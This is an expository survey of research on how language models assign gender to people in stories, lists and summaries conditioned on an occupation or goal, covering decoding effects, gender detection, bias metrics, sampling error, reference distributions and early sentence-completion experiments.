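# Gender Stereotypes in Text Generated from an Occupation or a Goal: Which People Language Models Include and Omit

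## How a prompt decides which people a text contains

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Much of that text includes people, such as characters in a story, experts named in a list, or speakers in a summary of a debate. Prompts often name an occupation without specifying who the people are, so the model has to fill in those details. Research on gender bias in these models examines the details they fill in, particularly whether they follow occupational stereotypes, such as that surgeons are men and nurses are women.

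The request "Write a 100-word story about a surgeon" is an occupation-conditioned prompt because it specifies only the character's job. But a 100-word English story about one person will almost always contain "she" or "he", and a first name usually indicates gender too. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, sent 100 differently worded prompts of this kind to four models, asking for stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses. Only 91 of 6,000 attempts left the character's pronoun unclear. The surgeon was "she" in 36% of the stories from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and in 80% of those from its successor, GPT-4.

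A text can sometimes leave a character's gender unstated. In *Neutrality Bites* (2026), six models wrote some 23,800 stories about animals, and in 57.2% of them the model either avoided gendering the animal or used a neutral pronoun such as "it". That pronoun is not suitable for a human character such as a surgeon. A user can also state a character's gender in the prompt. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested prompts with and without a stated gender, using short profiles of fictional workers. A specified-gender prompt states the worker's gender and shows how a model describes a woman or a man. An unspecified-gender prompt leaves the gender out and shows which one the model gives the worker.

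### From word probabilities to a woman or a man

Most language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) explains that the model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Conditioning means that these probabilities depend on the text so far, including the prompt. For example, replacing "surgeon" with "nurse" in "The surgeon put on" changes the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. These probabilities reflect the text the model learned from. According to AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), "doctor" and "CEO" occur more often with male pronouns in that text, and "nurse" and "secretary" with female ones.

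The first gendered word then becomes part of the text that the model uses to generate every later word. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a character's name as "a single decision that propagates through an entire story", and a first "she" affects the rest of a text in the same way.

The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the ones before it. The chance of a female surgeon is the sum of those products over every possible story that contains one:

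P(woman | "surgeon") = Σ P(story | "surgeon"), over all stories whose surgeon is a woman

That sum covers too many possible stories to write out, so researchers estimate it by sending the prompt many times and counting the results, as Menz and colleagues did with 500 surgeon stories per model. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a model can begin the story in only four ways and that the pronoun comes next.

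| Opening | Chance of the opening | Chance that "she" follows | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The surgeon" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| "Dr. Chen" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "Elena" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "James" | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Suppose a model writing about a surgeon favours men 60 to 40. If the software samples, drawing each word at random in proportion to its probability, about 400 of a thousand stories will have a female surgeon. Software that always takes the most likely word (greedy decoding) will write "The surgeon", then "he", in all thousand stories, turning the 60 to 40 split into 100 to 0.

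Greedy decoding can produce the gender that is less likely overall. If "The surgeon" has a probability of 0.40, "Dr. Chen" 0.30, "Elena" 0.30 and "James" 0, women make up 57% of the distribution. Greedy decoding still picks "The surgeon" and then "he", so every story is about a man.

Temperature, a setting between these extremes, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 for "he" and 0.4 for "she" become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. Other settings can remove rare options altogether. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) compares methods including top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability.

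The size of this effect varies in practice. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested "decision models", which return a probability for each of a few fixed answers so that an application can act on the top one. When asked who had written a child's phrase that carried no hint of gender, one of these models put a mean probability of 0.59 on "girl" rather than "boy". Among its top answers that named either, 89% were "girl", which is close to the toy case. The effect on stories was much smaller in *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), where greedy decoding with the model Qwen2.5 raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But these figures pool many prompts, which can hide larger changes, because an occupation whose protagonists become all women offsets one whose protagonists become all men.

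Che and colleagues mainly study diffusion language models, a less common design that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. For these models, even sampling at T = 1 may not preserve the split. LLaDA put 66% of its probability on a female manager but, under its default settings, made the manager a woman in 21% of stories. The software fills in the most probable words first. Che and colleagues show that for evenly balanced occupations these early words tend to suit a man, which shifts the odds toward a man before the model writes the first pronoun.

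Sampling also reproduces a model's distribution when it is narrow, so people to whom the model gives almost no probability rarely appear in the text. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models with prompts as bare as "Write a story". A character called Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, and 88.3% contained at least one word from a list of 11.

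### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, they train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had little or no training in carrying out requests. The second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that score well. The scores come from either a system that predicts human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Each step changes the next-token probabilities, so it can change who appears in a story even if nobody was thinking about gender.

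The first phase of training is much larger than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate versions are all public. Its base models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger of the two model sizes, the first phase took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Because the intermediate versions are public, researchers can put the same question to a model at each stage, though they have to word it differently. Gadhia and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 base model the opening of a narrative to complete and instructed the later versions to write one. Part of any difference between a base model and its assistant may therefore come from the prompt.

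### Invented, listed and summarised people

When a model writes a story about a surgeon, it invents the surgeon and can choose any name and gender, since no fact about the world would make the choice wrong. Some researchers word the prompt so that the model cannot leave the gender open. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked for a story opening "including the full name of the main character", who held a given job.

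When a user asks for a list of leading physicists, the model has to choose among real people, so a mostly male answer may be accurate. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models to recommend research papers, and men made up most of the papers' authors, in almost exactly the same proportion as in reality. By contrast, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) had models pick references from a pool of candidates and found that they favoured men. A model may also invent people when asked for real ones. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked for the coauthors of real scholars, and in one case DeepSeek R1 returned a list of names labelled "hypothetical examples".

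Summarization gives a model the least freedom over which people to include, because the source document already contains them and the model can only keep or drop them. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) define inclusion bias as a difference, based on apparent gender, in the chance that a person mentioned in the document also appears in the summary. To test for it, they changed names, titles and pronouns in 683 newswire texts so that half of the people in each read as women and half as men. They found no evidence that gender affected who appeared in the summaries. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) applies the idea to speakers in parliamentary debates.

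Whether a missing woman counts as an omission depends on which of these tasks the model was given. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that a claim of erasure must specify, among other things, the knowledge the text should reflect and a better alternative to compare it with, whether or not the system could realistically have produced it. For a summary, that knowledge comes from the source document. For a list of physicists, it is who belongs to the field, which is harder to establish. For an invented surgeon, no such record exists, so researchers have to choose a reference distribution, such as labour statistics, and defend the choice.

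"Selective entity generation" can describe this gender-dependent pattern of including or omitting people in generated text. The label is descriptive, not an established technical term. "Entity" here means a person, as it does for Steen and Markert.

### What a goal adds to an occupation

A goal-conditioned prompt fixes a purpose or an outcome, sometimes on top of a job: "Write a story about a surgeon that ends with the hospital making the surgeon head of department." The ending does not mention gender. It can still change the odds, because it favours the stories that lead up to it. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability,

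P(woman | surgeon, ending) = P(woman | surgeon) × P(ending | woman, surgeon) / P(ending | surgeon)

In the toy example, 40% of the surgeons are women. If 10% of the stories about women and 20% of the stories about men would end in this promotion even without the prompt mentioning it, promoted women appear in 4% of all stories and promoted men in 12%, so the share of women among promoted surgeons falls to 25%. A real model computes new probabilities for the longer prompt, and these may not follow the formula exactly, but an association between promotion and men in the training text would also lower the share of women. The word "leading" has a similar effect in a request for "the ten leading surgeons".

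Menz and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about goals, from prompts that put a single adjective for a trait or rank before the job title. When the adjective was "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic", fewer than 12% of the doctors and surgeons were women in each of the four models, including GPT-4. In GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, words for high rank, such as "senior" and "chief", led to fewer women among both doctors and surgeons than words for low rank. The proportion of women in stories about nurses hardly changed.

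### Stereotypes and two kinds of harm

*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) defines a stereotype as an overgeneralised belief about a person's attributes based on the group they belong to. An occupational gender stereotype applies such a belief to work. This differs from a statistic about who does a job. Menz and colleagues cite US Census data in which 18% of surgeons are women, so a model that never wrote a female surgeon would be overgeneralising from the fact that most surgeons are men. Chen and colleagues found that in recent models' stories, women outnumber men overall, but the ranking of occupations by gender still follows stereotypes.

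Researchers usually divide the harm this does into two kinds, allocational and representational. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Any harm from that search, or from a story about a male surgeon, is representational, because neither takes a job away from anyone.

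Allocational and representational harm are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Steen and Markert class omission from news summaries as allocational because it deprives people of visibility. Many authors justify work on stereotypes by pointing to later effects on hiring, which they rarely measure. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Blodgett and colleagues prefer to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define it by the real-world effects of what a system produces. On their account, counting pronouns measures a possible cause of harm, and showing the harm itself requires evidence about people.

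The research also fails to recognise some groups. Most studies count only women and men, largely because the figures they compare the output with do the same. Gadhia and colleagues say they did so because US labour statistics divide workers into two genders. Menz and colleagues set aside the few stories that used "they". The models' output also includes little beyond these two genders. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models, and none produced a neopronoun (a newer pronoun such as "xe") unless the prompt already contained it.

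## Measuring the gender of generated people

Most studies of who appears in generated text follow the same procedure. Researchers choose a list of occupations, write a prompt that names an occupation without hinting at gender, and send it many times in separate sessions. They then work out the gender of each main character, calculate the share of women or men for each occupation, and compare those shares with a reference distribution. Their choices can change the result, sometimes enough to turn a male majority into a female one.

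### Occupations, prompts and sessions

The reference data often limit which occupations a study can use. Chen and colleagues needed jobs with both a US labour statistic and a published rating of how male or female people consider the job, which left 106. The two sources also categorise some jobs differently. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups writers and authors together, while the ratings treat them as separate jobs. Gadhia and colleagues kept 15 of 284 job titles, partly based on the gender their base model tended to give each one. They acknowledge that this could favour occupations that the model tends to present as female, although the base model gave women more than their workforce share in nearly all of the 84 shortlisted titles.

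Some prompts push the model to indicate a gender more than others. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) used short requests such as "Generate a persona of a [occupation]". *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) used requests for longer texts: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for English learners. The profile prompt asks for the person's gender, and the exercise prompt asks for many third-person pronouns. These requests make gender easy to detect, but they also discourage the model from leaving it out.

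The wording of a single prompt may skew the share of women. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote 23 prompts per occupation, of which 13 were neutral, five positive and five negative. The type of prompt and the decoding settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. Wording could still have a sizeable effect within an occupation. The study pooled 220 occupations, and the share of women differs so much between, for example, carpenters and nurses that such an effect would explain little of the total variation. The result can therefore be consistent with the stories in the study by Menz and colleagues, in which the word "arrogant" made most doctors men.

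Separate sessions matter because a second surgeon story in the same chat would depend on the first, and the model might switch the surgeon's gender for variety. Chen and colleagues opened 75 sessions per occupation with each of ten models, producing 7,950 stories per model. Thaler and colleagues collected 50 responses for every combination of model, occupation, prompt and decoding setting, more than three million in all.

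### Detecting a character's gender

Three million texts are too many to read, so researchers use software to detect gender. Chen and colleagues extracted the main character's name and used a package to estimate whether it was a woman's or a man's. They chose names over pronouns because "she" may refer to another character, and a first-person story may contain no pronoun that reveals the narrator's gender. When they labelled 3,000 stories by hand, the software was right in 98.77% of them, with about 37 errors. The software left out only names that scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a character whose name scored 0.52 would count as a woman or a man even if the story used "they" throughout.

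Mickel and colleagues counted pronouns and titles instead. If "she", "her", "Mrs" and similar words outnumber "he", "his", "Mr" and similar words, the text counts as being about a woman. They tested this rule on texts whose prompts stated the gender. It was correct for more than 99.6% of women, men and non-binary people, and nearly all the rest were texts it could not classify. However, a prompt for "a surgeon who is a woman" probably produces more explicit gender cues than a prompt for "a surgeon". When the prompt left gender open, the rule identified a gender in 98.2% of the texts from Llama 3.1 and 94.3% of those from GPT-4o-mini, but in only 80.5% of those from GPT-3.5, and the accuracy test gives no information about the fifth it left unclassified.

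Gadhia and colleagues used a second language model to label each narrative "male", "female" or "none". They checked it on 9,600 narratives whose prompts specified a gender. The label matched that gender in 90.5% of cases, was "none" in 4.0% and was the other gender in 5.5%. The error rate is much higher than for counting pronouns, but these texts were harder to label. In 15.9% of them, the narrator wrote in the first person and used no gendered pronouns, so a pronoun count could not have determined the gender. Some of the mismatches may also be errors in the narratives rather than the labels, since a model can ignore the gender in its prompt.

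*BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared two automatic methods of detecting gender with the judgement of crowd workers. Models continued the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and the workers labelled 1,020 texts about professions as male, female or neutral. The first method, which counted gendered words, agreed with the workers in 84.7% of cases, but the workers saw a woman or a man in 40% of the texts it marked as neutral. The second used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and classified each text by its most strongly gendered word. It agreed with the workers in 91.3% of cases, but assigned a gender to 23% of the texts they considered neutral.

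| Detector | Texts used to check it | Correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Chen and colleagues) | 3,000 stories labelled by hand | 98.77% | Ambiguous names still count as female or male |
| Pronouns and titles (Mickel and colleagues) | Texts whose prompt stated the gender | Over 99.6% | Leaves up to a fifth of ordinary texts unclassified |
| Classifier model (Gadhia and colleagues) | 9,600 narratives with a stated gender | 90.5% | Gives the other gender in 5.5% of cases |
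| Word count (Dhamala and colleagues) | 1,020 texts labelled by crowd workers | 84.7% | Misses gender that readers notice |

The choice of detector can reverse a finding. Among texts about arts and entertainment from BERT, an early language model, Dhamala and colleagues' word count classified 104 as male and 68 as female. The embedding method classified 133 texts in the same set as male and 153 as female.

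Even a detector that errs equally often in both directions distorts the results. Let p be the true share of women and e the chance of labelling a person as the other gender. Then

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

In Gadhia and colleagues' check, 5.5 of every 96 texts that received a gender received the wrong one, so e is about 0.057. If women and men are equally likely to be mislabelled, an occupation with no women will seem to be 5.7% women, and one with only women will seem to be 94.3% women. These errors pull every share toward one half, so the most lopsided occupations look more balanced than they are.

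### What discarded texts hide

All these studies leave some texts out of their gender shares. Thaler and colleagues kept a response only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender. That rule removes a story about a female surgeon and her brother if the story refers to him as "he". Lum and colleagues dropped texts without gendered pronouns and counted a tie as female. Gadhia and colleagues excluded narratives labeled "none" when they calculated the odds of a woman.

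A reported share of women is therefore a percentage of only the texts with a detected gender. A model that writes about 60 women and 40 men gets the same score as one that writes about six women, four men and 90 people whose gender it never mentions. Dhamala and colleagues' data resemble the second case, since their measures detected a gender in only 6.57% of the texts about professions.

Texts that a detector fails to classify could change the result. Suppose a detector classifies 80.5% of a model's texts, as it did for GPT-3.5, and 60% of the classified texts are about women. Women then make up between 48.3% of all the texts, if none of the unclassified ones are about women, and 67.8%, if all of them are. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but a female majority is not certain.

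These rules work worst for people who are neither women nor men. The name detector and the classifier have no category for them. Mickel and colleagues' rule does, but it only counts a person as non-binary if the text contains "non-binary", "nonbinary" or "they/them" and uses neutral pronouns more often than gendered ones. If a text calls a surgeon "they" throughout but has none of these labels, the rule discards it. Mickel and colleagues' finding of no non-binary people from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 therefore means that there were no explicitly labelled ones.

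### Four measures and what each leaves out

Once every occupation has a share, researchers condense the list into a few numbers. Let P be the share of men in the model's texts about an occupation, R the share of men in the reference distribution, and N the number of occupations. The averaged male proportion deviation, which Chen and colleagues use, is the mean difference between the two:

AMPD = (1/N) Σ (P − R)

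A negative value means the model writes about fewer men than expected from the reference. Too many men in one occupation can cancel out too few in another.

Kendall's tau ignores the size of the shares and compares the order of the occupations. For each pair, it asks whether the model and the reference agree on which job has more men. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement,

τ = (C − D) / [N(N − 1)/2]

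A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The 106 occupations form 5,565 pairs, and if there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on the order of 80% of them. Ties occur, for example, when a model writes only women for several jobs, and statistical software usually adjusts the formula for them.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, whichever way they differ:

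TVD = ½ (|men's share − reference| + |women's share − reference|)

With only two genders, this reduces to |P − R|. Thaler and colleagues average it over occupations and use an equal split as the reference for their models' output. Their formula adds up gendered words, so a response with twenty uses of "he" weighs more than one with two. Lum and colleagues' "neutrality" score is the mean gap between men's and women's shares, which is twice the distance from an equal split.

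To compare output with training data, Thaler and colleagues subtract one women's share from the other:

amplification = (1/N) Σ (women's share in output − women's share in training data)

Despite its name, this figure measures the change in women's share from the training data to the output, not the change in gender imbalance. If women make up 20% of the carpenters in the training data and 40% in the output, the formula gives +0.20, though the distance from an equal split has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10. If their share instead falls from 20% to 10%, the formula gives −0.10, though the imbalance has grown. Here, amplification means a larger gender imbalance than in the training data, so only the fall to 10% counts.

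An invented example with four occupations shows how the measures can disagree. The first two columns of numbers give the share of men.

| Occupation | Workforce | Model output | Deviation | Workforce's distance from 0.5 | Output's distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
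| D | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.5375 | 0.3125 | −0.225 | 0.2875 | 0.3375 |

The model has raised the share of women in every job, by 22.5 percentage points on average. The order of the jobs from most to least male has not changed, so tau is 1. The two male-dominated jobs have moved closer to an equal split, but the two female-dominated jobs have moved away from it by a larger amount, so the mean distance from an equal split has risen from 0.2875 to 0.3375.

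Lum and colleagues also define a stereotype score, which is the share of the gender that people expect in a job minus the share of the other gender. If people expect men in jobs A and B and women in jobs C and D, the score is 0.575 for the workforce and 0.525 for the model's output. The model is slightly less stereotyped than the workforce by this measure, but it is further from an equal split.

One measure can also stay fixed while the others change. The next table compares the same output with two more invented outputs, using the same workforce as the reference.

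| Output for A, B, C, D | AMPD | Tau | Mean distance from workforce | Mean distance from equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.35, 0.10, 0.00 | −0.225 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.3375 |
| 0.05, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | −0.225 | −1 | 0.400 | 0.1875 |
| 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 | −0.0375 | 1 | 0.2675 | 0.0200 |

The models in the first two rows have the same average deviation, although the first preserves the occupational order and the second completely reverses it. The model in the third row has a perfect tau, although a reader would hardly notice any difference between the jobs. A claim that a model "is biased" therefore needs at least a measure of level, a measure of order, and the shares themselves. Tau alone is particularly easy to misread because a gap of two points and a gap of eighty can give the same value.

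### Sampling error

Each share is estimated from a limited number of texts. For n independent stories and a true share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 75 stories and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 11 points on either side. At a true share of 10%, it extends about 7 points. If none of the 75 stories includes a man, the model's true chance of writing one that does could still be almost 4%.

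The interval for the average over 106 occupations is only about one point either side, so chance cannot explain an average deviation of 20 points. But two occupations with shares near 50% must differ by about 16 points for the gap to be statistically significant, so the exact order of jobs with similar shares is unreliable.

Chance also inflates any measure that uses absolute distances, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel. A model equally likely to write a woman or a man in every occupation would still average about 4.6 points from an equal split with 75 stories per job, and 7.3 points with 30, the number that Lum and colleagues collected from each Llama 2 model. They estimate the uncertainty of their neutrality score with a folded normal distribution, which describes the absolute value of a normally distributed quantity, but they do not remove this inflation from the score.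 Raw distances from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

None of this accounts for errors in the detector or the effect of the prompt. Generating more stories from one prompt makes the estimate more precise only for that prompt.

### Choosing a reference distribution

Labour statistics are the most common reference. They are public and regularly updated, and they show whether a model exaggerates or reverses a real difference. Thaler and colleagues chose US figures partly because less than 2% of their training corpus is in languages other than English and it draws heavily on Western countries. But people use the same models in countries with very different workforces, as Mickel and colleagues acknowledge. The official categories can also be broad. For example, Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "scientist" with everyone in life, physical and social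 science occupations.

The larger objection is that few carpenters are women partly because of past barriers, and a model that matched the workforce exactly would repeat that pattern in its stories. Gadhia and colleagues therefore treat the statistics as a reference point, not a target.

Stereotype ratings are instead suited to testing whether a model reproduces what people believe about jobs. Chen and colleagues took ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 from a 2003 study and converted them to percentages with (rating − 1)/6, so a 4 becomes 50% and a 6 becomes 83%. This conversion is questionable, because someone who rates "plumber" a 6 has not necessarily estimated that 83% of plumbers are men. The ratings are also more than twenty years old. Tau largely avoids the conversion problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

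Chen and colleagues found that the order of occupations was closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics for all ten models, though the difference was small for GPT-4o (a tau of 0.57 against 0.54). Some of the gap could arise because the labour statistics cannot separate writers from authors, and so carry less information about order than the ratings do.

The choice between these two references affects how biased all the models look, but it cannot change their ranking by average deviation. Every model in Chen and colleagues' results scores about 5.4 points lower against the ratings than against the labour statistics. The gap must be the same for every model because the model's own shares cancel when one deviation is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference between the two references.

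An equal split between women and men needs no outside data and does not treat existing segregation as a norm. It makes sense for invented characters, who have no actual gender to get wrong, and particularly for children's stories, where the aim may be to show that any job is open to anyone. It fits less well when a text is meant to describe a real workforce. It also scores a model whose carpenters are 90% women the same as one whose carpenters are 90% men, although only the second follows the stereotype. A 50/50 target also leaves out non-binary people, so Mickel and colleagues separately compare the share of non-binary characters with the roughly 1.6% of the US population who identify as non-binary.

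Some researchers compare a model's output with other text. Dhamala and colleagues used the original Wikipedia sentences but warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline, because its authors are demographically skewed and its sentences show biases similar to the models'. Training data are not a standard for what a pattern should be either, though they can help explain where it came from.

For invented characters, an equal split is the most defensible standard for the overall gender balance. Stereotype ratings are the best guide to whether a model's ranking of occupations by gender share follows people's beliefs. Labour statistics are still useful because they let a reader tell whether a model exaggerates reality or departs from it.

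### Whether short tests predict long texts

Generating thousands of stories is expensive, and many developers rely on shorter tests. *ProText* (2026) sorts most existing benchmarks into three types: sentence templates that differ only in a detail such as a pronoun, openings for the model to complete, and multiple-choice questions. These tests are easy to repeat, and when researchers can read the model's probabilities directly, the results for a given set of prompts have no sampling error. How useful the tests are as evidence about stories depends on whether a model that scores well on them also writes less stereotyped stories.

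Lum and colleagues tested this with seven models from two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. One of their short tests used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." It measured whether the model linked the pronoun to the right person more readily when the answer fitted the stereotype. The other short tests gave the model an occupation followed by "is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. They then applied the same formulas to the bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises for the same 40 occupations.

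The short tests did not help identify the least biased model for longer texts. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests but in only two of the nine comparisons on longer texts. A size picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The pattern for Flan-PaLM was similar. Results on the three kinds of long text did not agree well either, so a good result on bedtime stories may not carry over to user profiles.

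Three model sizes are few to base a general rule on, and all seven models are now old. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 version of the work as finding no significant correlation between standard and long-form measures, but a moderate correlation could go undetected with so few models. The results justify rejecting the assumption that a short test can replace a long one, but they do not show that the two are unrelated in every model.

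*Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) provides similar evidence from speech models. It trained models to give stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral answers to multiple-choice questions, then examined their longer responses to spoken requests. The trained behaviour did not reliably carry over. Even after anti-stereotyped or neutral training, the models sometimes recommended nursing to female voices and leadership or administrative jobs in healthcare to male ones. The experiment concerns how a model treats its user, not whom it invents. But because it deliberately changes the models' multiple-choice answers, it tests whether that behaviour carries over more directly than a comparison of existing models would.

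A model's measured gender bias can depend on the format of its answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests three small models on 360 questions from a popular bias benchmark, using different answer formats. One question describes a boy and a girl after a maths class and asks which of them is bad at maths. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three when it had to pick from a list of answers, and the least biased when it could reply freely. Changing the order of the listed answers also altered the scores.

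All three models showed less bias on ambiguous questions when they answered freely, partly because they more often declined to choose between the two people. Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that the model they used to label the free answers may have put too many in the "unknown" category. A model can answer "neither of them" when asked who is bad at maths, but when it has to name a surgeon and write several paragraphs about them, it will usually make the surgeon a woman or a man.

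## Experiments with fixed sentence openings

The first experiments on this question used texts much shorter than a story. Researchers gave a model the opening of a sentence, such as "The woman worked as", and recorded how it continued. This suited the models of the time, such as GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. Newer models have since replaced those tested before 2025, so the earlier results are mainly of historical interest.

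An opening can state a person's gender and have the model supply the job, or the reverse. Both kinds can reveal a link between gender and work, but only an opening that states the job shows directly which gender the model gives to people in that job.

### From gender to job

For *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues wrote five openings about work, such as "XYZ had a job as", and five about reputation, such as "XYZ was known for". They replaced "XYZ" with "The woman", "The man" or a phrase for one of four other groups. For each group and each kind of opening, they collected 500 continuations from the small version of GPT-2 and 500 from an older Google model.

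Sheng and colleagues scored each continuation for "regard", meaning how favourably it presents the group. Ordinary sentiment software measured this poorly, with two popular tools rating a sentence about someone working as a pimp as neutral. They therefore trained a classifier on texts that people had labelled, and it was right about four times in five. GPT-2's continuations presented women less favourably than men when the opening was about work, but men less favourably than women when it was about reputation. Regard is a poor measure of occupational stereotypes, because a model that made every woman a nurse and every man an engineer might show no difference in regard.

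In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) counted the jobs named in 396,000 completions of openings such as "The woman works as a". The completions came from the small version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of the openings combined gender with a religion, an ethnicity or another trait, or used a first name, and 14,000 of the completions followed an opening that stated only gender.

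GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than it gave men. Eight jobs accounted for half of the completions about women, compared with sixteen for men. The top five jobs for women, which were waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher, made up 41% of women's jobs, while the top five for men made up 24% of men's. Among real American women, the five most common jobs cover 17%. Some of the difference between women's and men's jobs is only in wording, because Kirk and colleagues counted "waitress" and "waiter" as different jobs.

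*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) found a similar tendency in newer models. When choosing between occupations, the models were three to six times as likely to choose the one that stereotypically matched the person's gender.

### From job to gender

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model openings that named an occupation, such as "The detective was a". They then compared the probability of male words, such as "man", with that of female words, such as "woman". Male words were more probable for 83% of the 388 occupations, including banker, legislator, mason and sheriff. Female words were more probable for nurse, midwife, receptionist and housekeeper.

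The 83% is the share of occupations for which male words were more likely than female ones, however small the difference. To measure its size, Brown and colleagues also averaged the logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability across occupations. The average was −1.11, so male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones. When the opening called the worker competent, as in "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, which makes male words about eight and a half times as likely. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, almost the same as with neither adjective.

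### Why one direction does not give the other

Suppose that a model makes 10% of its female workers nurses and 2% of its male ones. It plainly associates nursing with women. Whether most of its nurses are women also depends on the base rate, which is how often the model writes about women at all. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(woman | nurse) = P(nurse | woman) × P(woman) / [P(nurse | woman) × P(woman) + P(nurse | man) × P(man)]

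The next table applies the rule to 1,000 invented workers at three base rates.

| Women among all workers | Female nurses | Male nurses | Women's share of nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| 25% | 25 | 15 | 63% |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The association is equally strong in every row, since the odds that a nurse is a woman are always five times the odds that a randomly chosen worker is. Yet most nurses in the top row are men. The same base rate applies to every job, so changing it raises or lowers the share of women in all of them without changing their order. A gender-to-job experiment can therefore show which jobs a model links most closely to women, but not whether women are a majority in any of them.

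Completions of "The woman works as a" show which jobs a model gives women. Inferring how often the model makes people in a particular job women also requires the job's base rate, which is how often the model mentions that job overall. A model might make nearly all its midwives women and still almost never complete the sentence with "midwife", because it rarely mentions midwives.

Fixed openings affect the best-known finding of Kirk and colleagues, that GPT-2 separated women and men into different jobs less than the US labour market does. They generated equal numbers of completions for women and men, so they rescaled the completions to match women's and men's shares of the US workforce. After rescaling, women's share of GPT-2's completions was on average 8.7 percentage points above their real share in jobs where they are under 25% of workers, and 6.5 points below it in jobs where they are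 over 75%.

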